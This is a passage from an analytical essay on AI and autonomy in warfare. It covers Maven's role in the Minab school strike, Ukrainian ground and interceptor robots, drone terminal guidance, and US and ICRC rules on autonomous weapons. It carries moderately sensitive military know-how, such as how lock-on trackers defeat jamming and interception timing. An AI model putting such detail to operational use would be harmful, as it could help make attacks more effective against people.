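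*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that Maven combines intelligence from many sources, identifies high-priority targets and helps to choose the weapons for attacking them. It isn't an autonomous weapon. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, insisted that humans always make the final decision on targets, according to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*, which means that people were in the loop, in the terms used here.

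A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each target could have received more attention than that because many officers worked at once and had prepared some of the list earlier. If checking a target took one person an hour, 42 people working around the clock could have checked all thousand in a day. The campaign's pace therefore depended partly on how many people the Pentagon employed to check targets.

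One of the first day's targets was a compound in the southern city of Minab, where Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, by Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, puts the death toll between 157 and 168. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children. Other counts range from about 150 to 175.

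The reports agree that the United States was using old information, but they differ on why nobody noticed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and a common human error was more likely. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the targeting platform itself contained alerts. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their account.

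A Bloomberg investigation in September put more of the blame on how people had used the software. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review described a series of preventable failures that included overreliance on AI, according to Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. A more detailed retelling comes from Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter whose headline goes further than its evidence:

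- Walls had separated the school from the neighbouring military base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings.
- An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database.
- The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site.
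- Maven condensed hours of work on target lists into minutes, and some staff expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. It didn't flag the school.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, however, the company added functions to Maven for re-examining intelligence and flagging inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed. These additions don't prove that the earlier version malfunctioned, since a program can work as specified and still lack a check that its users assume it has.

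The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are hard to reconcile on whether the platform alerted the officers. If it did and they dismissed the alerts, they failed to use a working safeguard, but if they were relying on an alert that never came, they had misunderstood what the software could do. Both accounts could be true if the platform warned that many files were old without indicating that this compound now held a school.

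The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is also unclear. The New York Times reported that it worked with Maven to identify points of interest but didn't directly create targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know what role it had played in the strike (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its findings, but O'Connor reports that it had not done so by 26 November. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers complained in the summer that Congress still hadn't seen the work investigators had reportedly submitted in April. Every account of the review's conclusions therefore relies on unnamed officials, who may have reasons to blame the software, the staffing cuts or each other.

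### A deadline that people chose

The Minab strike differs from the earlier accidents because the target wasn't approaching anyone. The school had been visibly separate from the base for about nine years. A delay might have let leaders or mobile missile launchers escape, but the compound couldn't move, and its file was already years old.

Time was short because the order was for an extensive assault and few people were available to review it. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators had exceedingly little time to make sure that targets were legitimate. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told MyJoyOnline that the emphasis on speed and scale leaves very little time for meaningful verification.

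A planner who chooses to hurry still has a duty of precaution, and Human Rights Watch concluded in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to meet that duty. The UN considers the strike a war crime, according to heise online's *UN* (2026).

More automation of a different kind might have prevented the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts hope software could check targets against public services such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. Such a check would take seconds, so it wouldn't slow the campaign much. But it would miss schools that aren't on the map, and if it flagged 300 of 1,000 targets, overworked staff might begin to dismiss the flags too.

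Better image recognition is a less obvious remedy. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions. Those figures are old for software of this kind. They also have little bearing on Minab if the error was a wrong label in a database, because even a program that recognised playgrounds perfectly would have helped only if somebody had set it to look at a recent image.

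### Successes and near misses that leave no record

Most of these cases are well known because people died and investigations followed. Automatic defences have also saved lives, as when USS Gravely's Phalanx shot down a Houthi missile about a mile from the ship in January 2024. But navies don't publish how many hours their guns spend in automatic mode or how often the guns track an airliner without firing, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate.

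Even a record with no accidents would be limited evidence of safety. If a system has fired at n real threats and never hurt a bystander, the true rate of such accidents could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 interceptions without an accident, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Human successes are just as hard to count. In August 2007, Colonel David Sullivan was supervising a drone crew in Nevada that was ten minutes from firing a missile at four men on an Afghan hilltop. He noticed that two of them were doing sit-ups and push-ups, which he had never seen Taliban fighters do. Commanders checked with their units again, and the men turned out to be American soldiers. The story is public because Sullivan told it to Anderson, and there is no list of the times when an officer missed such a detail. A person can notice something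 that no programmer had thought to include, as Sullivan did, but he had minutes in which to notice it.

Human approval in the Iran campaign is also hard to judge, because the Pentagon hasn't published how many proposed targets officers rejected, and the number can't be inferred from the 1,000 strikes. If officers rejected 200 of 1,200 proposed targets, their approval was a real check that failed at Minab. If they rejected two of 1,002, they were probably confirming whatever appeared on the screen.

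Some of the failures may also go unrecorded. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cut key staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a records database. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military can't know whether its AI tools are making things better or worse unless it assesses the effects of the operations that use them. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an outside study of an earlier campaign, examined the first American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that AI targeting had reduced civilian harm.

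## Ground and air robots fighting each other in Ukraine

Engineers designed Phalanx and Patriot mainly to stop missiles and aircraft. In Ukraine, the targets are increasingly other robots: small drones, ground vehicles carrying supplies, and the Shahed, a propeller-driven attack drone of Iranian design that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities by the thousand. People operate most of the small machines from shelters behind the front. Most of the information about their battles comes from the two armies, and Ukraine's army and robot makers have a reason to exaggerate because they also want to attract allies and customers.

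### Assaults without infantry

On 20 December 2024, Volodymyr Dehtiarov, a spokesman for Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade, said on national television that the brigade had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without infantry. According to The Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*, he said the brigade used dozens of machines, including explosive FPV drones and ground robots with machine guns. He didn't say when the attack took place.

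The Wall Street Journal later watched footage that Ukraine supplied, and 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* relays its account. Russian FPV drones flew at the ground robots and nearly destroyed one, which fired its machine gun back at the Russian line. The robot's operator was apparently aiming at the Russian positions, not at the drone. The brigade took the position, and the soldiers it sent in to secure it found Russian dead. (404 Media dates the attack to December 2025, a year after Dehtiarov announced it.)

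The footage is strong evidence that the clash happened, but the Ukrainians chose what to show. The Journal reported 50 aerial drones but gave no number for the ground robots, so the aerial drones may have done most of the damage.

In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said its machines had taken a Russian position in the Kharkiv region and captured the men inside. In the brigade's account, FPV drones and an explosive ground robot struck the position first. When a second robot approached, the surviving soldiers signalled that they wanted to surrender, and drones led them to Ukrainian lines. The brigade published video, but nobody outside it has confirmed the whole sequence.

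The brigade's robot unit, NC13, also reported that one ground robot with a heavy machine gun had held a position for about 45 days. Its commander, Mykola Zinkevych, said that no soldiers were there with it. The robot needed maintenance and ammunition about every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all. The unit is the only source for the claim, which is hard to judge without knowing how often the Russians attacked, because a machine gun can hold a position for a long time if attacks are rare.

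In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that uncrewed machines alone had taken an enemy position "for the first time in the history of this war", and that its defenders had surrendered. He didn't name the operation. 404 Media suggested he meant the Lyptsi attack, but accounts of that attack mention no prisoners. The July 2025 capture fits his description better, though it took place nine months before his announcement.

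Zelensky also said that ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in three months and saved lives as many times. *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, published by the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, gives monthly figures that total 24,543 for January to March. Different cut-off dates could explain the gap. The claim about lives is less plausible, because most missions delivered supplies or evacuated the wounded, and many soldiers would have survived the same trips on foot.

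By the end of August the year's total had reached 111,377 missions. UNITED24 Media reports only "dozens" of assaults, and even a hundred would be less than 0.1% of the total. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary on Zelensky's announcement, called the capture a milestone but predicted that ground robots would matter most in supporting roles for the foreseeable future, which the mission counts support.

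### The fighting near Lyman

Robots played a larger part in Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive near Lyman, in the Donetsk region, in September and October 2026. The Third Army Corps, which now includes NC13, described two new tactics. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's 3rd Corps makes history by dropping combat robots behind Russian lines* reports that in one, heavy drones dropped explosive ground robots behind Russian lines. In the other, according to RBC-Ukraine, robots fired two grenade launchers at Russian positions and then exploded inside the shelters. The corps said the operators could be tens of kilometres away.

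The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal (2026) reports that the corps liberated more than 176 square kilometres. It cites Zinkevych as saying that robots took on up to 80% of supply tasks and 90% of evacuations. The outlet adds that the robots in effect replaced about 6,000 infantry, but this figure is hard to reproduce. All of Ukraine's ground robots completed about 810 missions a day in August, so even if the corps had run every one, each mission would have had to replace about seven soldiers.

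Axe (2026), in *Armored assaults aren't dead*, credits infantry in armoured trucks with reversing a year of Russian gains. Robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but soldiers still had to ride in and hold the captured ground.

In November, Russian Telegram channels reported an attack by 28 Ukrainian ground robots near Lyman. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists the force as the channels described it:

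- two robots with Mk 19 automatic grenade launchers;
- 18 robots with two AT4 anti-tank launchers each;
- eight robots carrying explosives to detonate at the Russian positions.

An AT4 fires only once, so those 18 robots had 36 shots between them. 24 Kanal places the attack near the Chornyi Zherebets river and says that, according to Russian sources, FPV drones and air-dropped munitions stopped it. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, accepts that the Russian drones won but thinks the next 28 robots might get through, because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of them.

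The Israeli military commentator Yigal Levin drew attention to visual evidence of the fight, so the channels' word isn't the only evidence that it happened. The number of robots and the outcome are Russian claims. The channels had a reason to exaggerate the size of the force they said their side had beaten, but little reason to invent a Ukrainian capability that they called worrying.

This attack was close to fully robotic combat, since Ukrainian ground robots were fighting Russian flying ones, but it was a mixed theatre because soldiers held the positions under attack. 24 Kanal considers it a breakthrough because no Ukrainian infantry took part, so none died. That is a benefit, but the robots don't seem to have captured anything, and the attack probably didn't need fewer people than an infantry attack would have. With one operator per robot, it would have occupied 28 people, about as many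 as an infantry platoon, plus the crews of any drones overhead.

### Drones hunting ground robots

Most fights between air and ground robots are smaller and more one-sided. A pilot spots a supply robot on a track and flies a drone into it. Drones struck 215 Russian ground robots in March and 511 in August, about 16 a day that month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026), which uses figures from DELTA, the Ukrainian army's combat data system.

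The risk of each trip for a Russian robot can't be calculated from these figures, because Russia doesn't publish how many trips its robots make. If they made 5,000 trips in August, Ukraine hit a robot on one trip in ten, but if they made 25,000, as Ukraine's robots did, the rate was one in fifty.

The ministry also claims that Russia has to replace each lost robot with other resources and manpower. If so, destroying supply robots may lead the enemy to send soldiers down the same road. A fight between robots with nobody nearby could therefore put more people within range of later drone attacks.

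### Interceptor drones

The largest contest between robots is in the air. When radar detects a Shahed, a crew launches an interceptor drone, and a pilot steers it towards the Shahed until the interceptor's camera picks it up. The interceptor then rams the Shahed or explodes next to it. Neither aircraft carries people, but there may be people on the ground below them.

Price is a large part of interceptor drones' appeal. According to UNITED24 Media, an interceptor costs $3,000 to $5,000, while a Shahed can cost more than $100,000. The same article cites Zelensky's figure of 68% for the interceptors' average success rate, which is hard to reconcile with the army's figures for February 2026. Ukrinform's *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv* reports about 6,300 sorties and just over 1,500 Russian drones destroyed, or one for every 4.2 sorties.

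Both could be true if they measure different things. Suppose each sortie has a 24% chance of success and crews send up to four interceptors at the same Shahed, one after another, stopping when one hits. The chance of destroying it is then

1 − 0.76⁴ ≈ 0.67.

Zelensky might also have left out sorties in which the pilot never found the target. Even at the lower rate, destroying one Russian drone would cost only $13,000 to $21,000 if every sortie used up an interceptor.

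Some headlines make the interceptors look more successful than they were. *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) cites Yurii Cherevashenko, the colonel in charge of uncrewed air defence, who said that interceptors accounted for 30% of the drones Ukraine destroyed. Their share of all the drones Russia launched was lower. Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months* has a similar problem. The defence minister said that interceptors' share of the Shaheds shot down had doubled, which could happen even if Ukraine shot down no more Shaheds than before.

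The number of targets destroyed still grew quickly. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine boosts drone interception rate by 55%, army chief says* (2026) reports that interceptors destroyed more than 2,300 targets in March. Later totals aren't directly comparable, because they cover the whole "small" air defence network, which also uses helicopters. That network destroyed over 2,100 Russian assets in April, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's "small" air defence downs over 2,100 Russian assets in one month* (2026), and 3,500 drones in May, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine's small air defense network downs 3,500 drones in May*.

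The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine says it shot down 33,000 Russian drones in March* (2026) gives a far larger figure. That figure covers drones "of various types", so it presumably includes the small ones that both armies fly over the front in huge numbers.

Outside analysts agree that Ukraine's defences improved in the spring. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* counted 886 hits from 5,131 launches in December 2025, about 17%. In May, Russia launched a record 7,503 long-range drones, but Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation, found that interception rates had recently grown faster than launches, so fewer drones were getting through. Analysts outside Ukraine still depend heavily on what its Air Force publishes, so these checks are not fully independent.

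Automation doesn't account for all of the improvement. Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026) describes earlier shortages of radar and training time, and a rigid hierarchy that delayed decisions. An army can shorten such delays by letting junior officers decide, without automating the decision.

### Jet-powered drones

Russia responded with faster drones. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, report that Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, and that the gap between launches and interceptions widened again.

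The jets fly at around 400 km/h, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026). An ordinary Shahed flies at roughly 185 km/h, so an interceptor that flies at 300 km/h can catch one from behind. If the pilot first sees the Shahed on camera at 500 metres, there are about 16 seconds to steer into it. The same interceptor is too slow to catch a jet from behind, so it has to meet the jet head-on, at a combined 700 km/h, and the pilot has only 2.6 seconds over the same distance. That is barely enough time to correct the aim once, so engineers have a strong reason to automate the final approach or build faster interceptors.

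Faster drones can also cut the reaction time of mobile fire groups, which shoot at drones from trucks, from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). Doubling a drone's speed only halves its flight time, so six seconds is probably a bad case, perhaps a jet-powered drone that the crew notices late.

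But the defenders have more time than a crew's six seconds. A jet that crosses the border 100 kilometres away takes 15 minutes to arrive. If radar operators follow it and send its track to the crew, somebody can decide that it is hostile long before anyone sees it. Only the aiming then has to happen within the six seconds, and a machine can aim without deciding what to attack.

Ukraine's reported interception rates have risen since September:

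| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones | Other drones |
|---|---|---|
| September | 55% or 71% | Not given |
| October | 66% | 89% (ordinary Shaheds) |
| One week in late November | 77% | 91% |
| Early December | 80% | 95–100% (ordinary Shaheds) |

September has two figures because the official accounts conflict. Zelensky said Ukraine intercepted about 55% of 2,730 jets, or roughly 1,500. The Ministry of Defence counted 1,935 shot down, which would be 71%. The October rates come from the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026), and the late November rates come from Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026).

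According to the October account, 4,859 of 6,473 drones were destroyed. Together with the separate rates for the two types, this implies that about 60% of the drones were jets and that jets made up more than four-fifths of those that got through.

The December figures come from Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) also quotes him as saying that piloted F-16 fighters shoot down 40% of all the jet-powered drones that Ukraine destroys. Ukraine brought people back into the fight because the Russian drones had become too fast for most of its own.

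Those pilots also make automatic interception more dangerous. An interceptor that attacked any fast, hot object over Kyiv could hit a Ukrainian F-16, much as Patriot hit friendly aircraft in 2003. Civilians on the ground are at risk whether or not the defenders fire. Fenbert notes that 95% more civilians were killed in October 2026 than a year earlier, and that jet drones and ballistic missiles both contributed. Debris from an interception can also kill people, but a Shahed that reaches an apartment block will usually do more harm than one that breaks up above it.

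### What people decide and what software does

The robots differ in how much they leave to people. This is the usual division, though individual models vary:

| Machine | What a person decides | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Supply robot | Destination, route and usually the driving | Little |
| Armed ground robot | Where to go, what to shoot and when | May highlight enemy positions |
| FPV drone | The target and most of the flight | Steadies the aircraft; on some models, steers the last stretch |
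| Interceptor drone | Whether to launch, and at what | Helps to find the target; on some models, steers the last stretch |
| Shahed | The target's coordinates, before launch | Flies the route and dives |

RAND describes the ground robots as mostly remotely operated, with automation for specific tasks such as highlighting enemy positions. 24 Kanal writes, without giving a source, that robots dropped behind Russian lines drive autonomously to assigned targets. Even if that is right, somebody assigned the targets. The Shahed is the most independent machine in the table, but its target is usually chosen in advance. A standard Shahed flies to fixed coordinates and doesn't search for targets, so it isn't an autonomous weapon in the sense used here.

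Terminal guidance, which steers a drone in the last seconds of its flight, comes closer. FPV pilots often lose the picture just before impact, because a jammer protects the target or because the drone has dropped behind a hill or trees. The pilot therefore marks the target on the screen while the link still works. The software stores that patch of the image, finds it again in each new frame and steers the drone to keep it centred. This needs no radio link, so jamming no longer stops the attack.

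The makers of these modules report large gains. In a 2025 study for CSIS, the analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. That would reduce the average number of drones needed for each hit from 5–10 to fewer than two. The estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial, and the benefit must depend on the weather, the target and camera quality.

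The pilot has still chosen the target, but has chosen it earlier. For a drone flying at 30 m/s, the delay between the lock and the impact is:

| Distance at lock | Time until impact |
|---|---|
| 300 m | 10 s |
| 500 m | 17 s |
| 1,000 m | 33 s |

If the link fails right after the lock, nobody can call off the attack before impact. Engineers want to lock on from further away because this defeats stronger jamming, but each extra 300 metres adds ten seconds in which a soldier can surrender or a civilian can walk up to the target. The software could also lose track of a ground robot behind a bush and lock on to the man next to it.

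A tracker that only follows the marked vehicle doesn't select a target, but one that searches for a similar vehicle after losing the first does. A software update could add this function without changing the drone's camera, computer or outward appearance.

Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia already had a drone, the V2U, that could find and choose targets by itself. The parts in the wreckage, including a small but powerful computer, make this technically plausible. But investigators can't tell from them whether the drone chose its own target on a given flight, and Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as uncontrolled.

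### Why the robots still need people

Battery life is the simplest limit on ground robots. The Kyiv Independent says the Ratel S, a small explosive robot from 2023, runs for 40 to 50 minutes at average speed, or up to two hours if it drives slowly. At an assumed 8 km/h, it would travel six kilometres in 45 minutes. RAND notes that the enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front, so a person or another machine has to bring a robot like this through most of that zone before it sets off. Newer robots go further, and heavy drones can drop robots in place to avoid the drive, but people still have to charge the batteries and load both machines.

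Terrain also limits ground robots. RAND notes that most use wheels or tracks because these are cheap and simple to repair, while infantry can climb, jump and wade. A ditch that a soldier crosses in seconds can end a robot's mission. If a robot overturns or throws a track under fire, its operators must abandon it or send people or another robot to recover it.

A robot also needs a connection to its operator. Hills and plants block radio more on the ground than in the air, and radio can also be jammed. A fibre-optic cable can't be jammed, but RAND notes that it limits the robot's range and can be cut by blasts, shrapnel or rough ground. Satellite links reach further but can depend on another country. In October 2026, restrictions on American satellite services exposed how much Ukraine relied on them, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions*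 (2026). Better autonomous driving would reduce the need for a link, but RAND considers a battlefield at least as hard to drive through as a city. It also requires processing power, which makes each robot more expensive if it is on board and requires a link if it is elsewhere.

Holding ground may be the hardest task to automate. The 45-day robot could stop people from crossing an area within range of its gun. Soldiers who occupy a village also search cellars, deal with residents, treat the wounded and repair their own defences. At Lyptsi and in Operation Vivaldi, people went in after the machines to do this kind of work.

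Robots have therefore changed where people are more than how many people an operation needs. RAND likewise finds that remote control doesn't drastically reduce the number of personnel, but the operator survives when the robot is destroyed. For an army short of soldiers, that is a good reason to buy robots even if each one keeps a person fully occupied.

After RAND published its commentary in April, monthly missions more than doubled by August, and Operation Vivaldi used armed robots on a scale the commentary didn't discuss. But the commentary's main conclusion still holds up well. Evidence from the autumn shows robots helping infantry to advance, and the one large attack by ground robots alone appears to have failed.

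### Surrendering to a robot

Soldiers surrendered to flying drones years before ground robots took prisoners. 404 Media describes a well-known case from 2022. Ukraine then began using drones for surrenders arranged through a programme called "I Want to Live". A Russian soldier could make an appointment by text message, wait for a Ukrainian drone and follow it out with his hands up. Ukraine's armed forces also published video instructions.

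An arranged surrender gives the operator time. The soldier has said who he is and where he will be, and an officer can warn nearby units and choose a route that avoids mines. The men in the bunker in July 2025 had not arranged their surrender. In such a case, the operator must work out from a camera image what a gesture means and whether everyone in the position is surrendering or only the man in view. Someone may also be faking surrender, which the law of war forbids, to lure Ukrainian soldiers into the open.

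The operator's own life isn't at stake, so there is usually time to keep watching, but the robot's battery may limit how long. A drone with five minutes of power left can't lead a man on a one-hour walk. Another drone may be able to take over, but if none is available, the operator still may not attack someone who has clearly surrendered. *Additional Protocol I* requires troops who capture someone they can't evacuate to release him and take all feasible precautions for his safety. A drone crew presumably owes at least the same to someone who surrenders to it.

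One operator's decision also isn't enough to protect a surrendering soldier. The fighting at Lyptsi involved about 50 aerial drones, and if each had its own pilot, news of a surrender to one robot would have to reach all the other pilots before any of them attacked. The soldier's own side may fire on him too. And if an FPV drone locks on to his position from 500 metres and then loses its link, no message can stop it during the last 17 seconds.

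Explosive ground robots move slowly enough that designers could make them stop by default, rather than continue and detonate, whenever they lose contact near a trench. The attackers would sometimes lose a robot and its explosives to the enemy, but a soldier who surrendered after the video feed froze might survive.

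## Where governments, officers and the public draw the line

In Ukraine, people still choose the targets for most of the robots. Official rules on autonomous weapons are another kind of evidence, because officials who write exceptions to them must specify when a machine may fire with less human involvement than usual. The exceptions show what a government will accept, but they are weaker evidence of what combat requires, since officials can be wrong and may write rules to fit weapons their government already owns.

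### Weapons that skip the Pentagon's senior review

The most detailed public example is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires most autonomous weapons to pass a senior review, in which three top officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports.

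Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships, aircraft or vehicles with people in them against "time-critical or saturation attacks";
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment.

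The operator-supervised weapons on this list may select only "materiel targets", so a gun that selects people as targets needs the senior review. Commanders also need approval to use an exempt weapon outside its category, such as by using a base's anti-rocket gun against infantry.

The exemption for crewed ships and bases closely matches the argument from speed but doesn't independently confirm it, because the drafters had a bureaucratic reason to include it as well as a tactical one. Paul Scharre, who describes his role in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot had by then been in service for decades, and without the exemption such weapons would have needed approval from three very senior officials.

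The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is harder to explain by the need for speed, because its wording doesn't mention time-critical or saturation attacks. As written, it would let a supervised gun protect a slow uncrewed cargo boat from an equally slow attacker without senior review. The comparison of expected deaths showed that accepting a machine's mistakes is hardest to justify when a late response would lose only a robot. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 text exempted only the defense of crewed bases and platforms. One possible reason for the change is that an uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to defend it and may lose its radio link. If the link fails, though, nobody is supervising the gun, so the exemption arguably no longer applies.

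The wording also has an odd result for infantry. An autonomous gun that defends a squad in an open field doesn't obviously qualify for exemption, because the squad is neither an installation nor a platform. Yet a gun that defends the squad's supply robot does qualify. A Pentagon lawyer might interpret "installation" to include a trench. The drafters were probably thinking of ships, bases and uncrewed vessels far from people, rather than a small robot that travels with soldiers.

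A "materiel" target can still have people inside it. The 2012 version allowed supervised weapons to engage targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets", and the current version limits them to equipment. Both versions would count a crewed fighter jet as equipment, including the British Tornado and the American F/A-18 that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003. The rule therefore has the same weakness as Canning's plan to let machines attack only weapons.

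### What "human judgment" requires

Every weapon the directive covers, exempt or not, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A 2018 US white paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and even between functions of the same weapon.

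A commander can therefore satisfy the directive with an advance decision. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for further input. This rule would stop Tan's drone swarm from chasing a tank into the next valley when it arrives to find that the enemy tanks have scattered. It helps less if the tanks are still inside the approved area but a refugee convoy has joined them.

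If jamming cut the link to a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle, the 2012 text explicitly barred the weapon from selecting targets that an operator hadn't already chosen. The current exemption has a similar effect because it covers only semi-autonomous weapons with no mode meant for autonomous operation. It would cover an FPV drone that only follows a marked truck, but not one designed to search for another truck after losing the first.

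The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", though a recent law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the waiver as a loophole. It cites a spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, when the policy was seven years old, that the Pentagon had not yet required any weapon to go through the review. Either the United States had developed nothing that needed senior approval, or the exemptions had covered everything it had developed.

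American allies use similarly flexible phrases, which don't specify what a gunner should do with only five seconds to act. According to a comparison on The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain's rules refer to "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles to "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and ordered yearly reviews after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. No revised text seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to American policy.

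In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, worried that a hasty rewrite could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less concerned. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he also thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role into law.

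The 2023 directive does not require a human operator in the loop, although the same article quotes a defence official who claimed that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive exempts some weapons from senior review even though their operator is only on the loop, meaning able to supervise and intervene. Other autonomous weapons can pass that review without even this supervision.

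The directive also leaves out much of the software that now influences who dies. It applies to weapon systems, so a targeting platform such as Maven falls largely outside it. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. The rules would then come closer to covering the mistake at Minab, which was in the target file. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing in September raised the same concern about checks on targets.

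### The Red Cross position and a robot with people beside it

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that states adopt binding rules prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that apply force against people. For other autonomous weapons, it suggested restricting the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the situations in which forces use them, for example by allowing them only where there are no civilians. It also wanted people to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

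The American directive and the ICRC's recommendations agree more than one would expect from the public argument. Both treat a gun that shoots at missiles as a much easier case than a machine that selects people as targets. They disagree about what to do with the second kind of weapon, which the Pentagon would send to three officials for review and the ICRC would ban.

| Situation | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | ICRC recommendations (2021) |
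|---|---|---|
| Supervised gun fires at a missile approaching a crewed ship | No senior review | Permitted within limits |
| Supervised gun protects an uncrewed boat from a drone | No senior review, even if there is plenty of time | Permitted within limits |
| Autonomous drone hunts for military trucks behind the front | Senior review | Possibly permitted, with limits on area, time and nearby civilians |
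| Sentry gun selects and fires at infantry | Senior review | Prohibited |

Neither rule deals well with an enemy robot that has people beside it. Suppose again that the robot turns its machine gun on a squad while an enemy soldier next to it raises his hands. The Pentagon's rule treats the robot as a materiel target, and only the general duty to obey the law of war protects the man. Under the ICRC's rule, the ban on attacking people doesn't clearly apply, because the shot is aimed at an object. Keeping such weapons away from civilians wouldn't protect him either, because he is a soldier. Whoever writes the firing rules must still choose between a grenade and a short burst at the robot's gun.

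If the person beside the robot is a farmer, the ICRC's suggested limit would keep the autonomous weapon out of the area, and the squad would have to rely on an operator who may be too slow. The directive would let the commander use the weapon if the expected harm to the farmer wasn't excessive, which would give the squad more protection and the farmer less.

A strict version of the ICRC's limit, a ban on autonomous weapons near civilians, would also forbid automatic interceptors over cities, where people most need them to stop a Shahed heading for an apartment block. The ICRC offers the limit as an example, and a treaty could exempt weapons that shoot down incoming munitions. The drafters would then have to decide how reliably the machine must rule out a crewed aircraft.

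### Two more years of talks in Geneva

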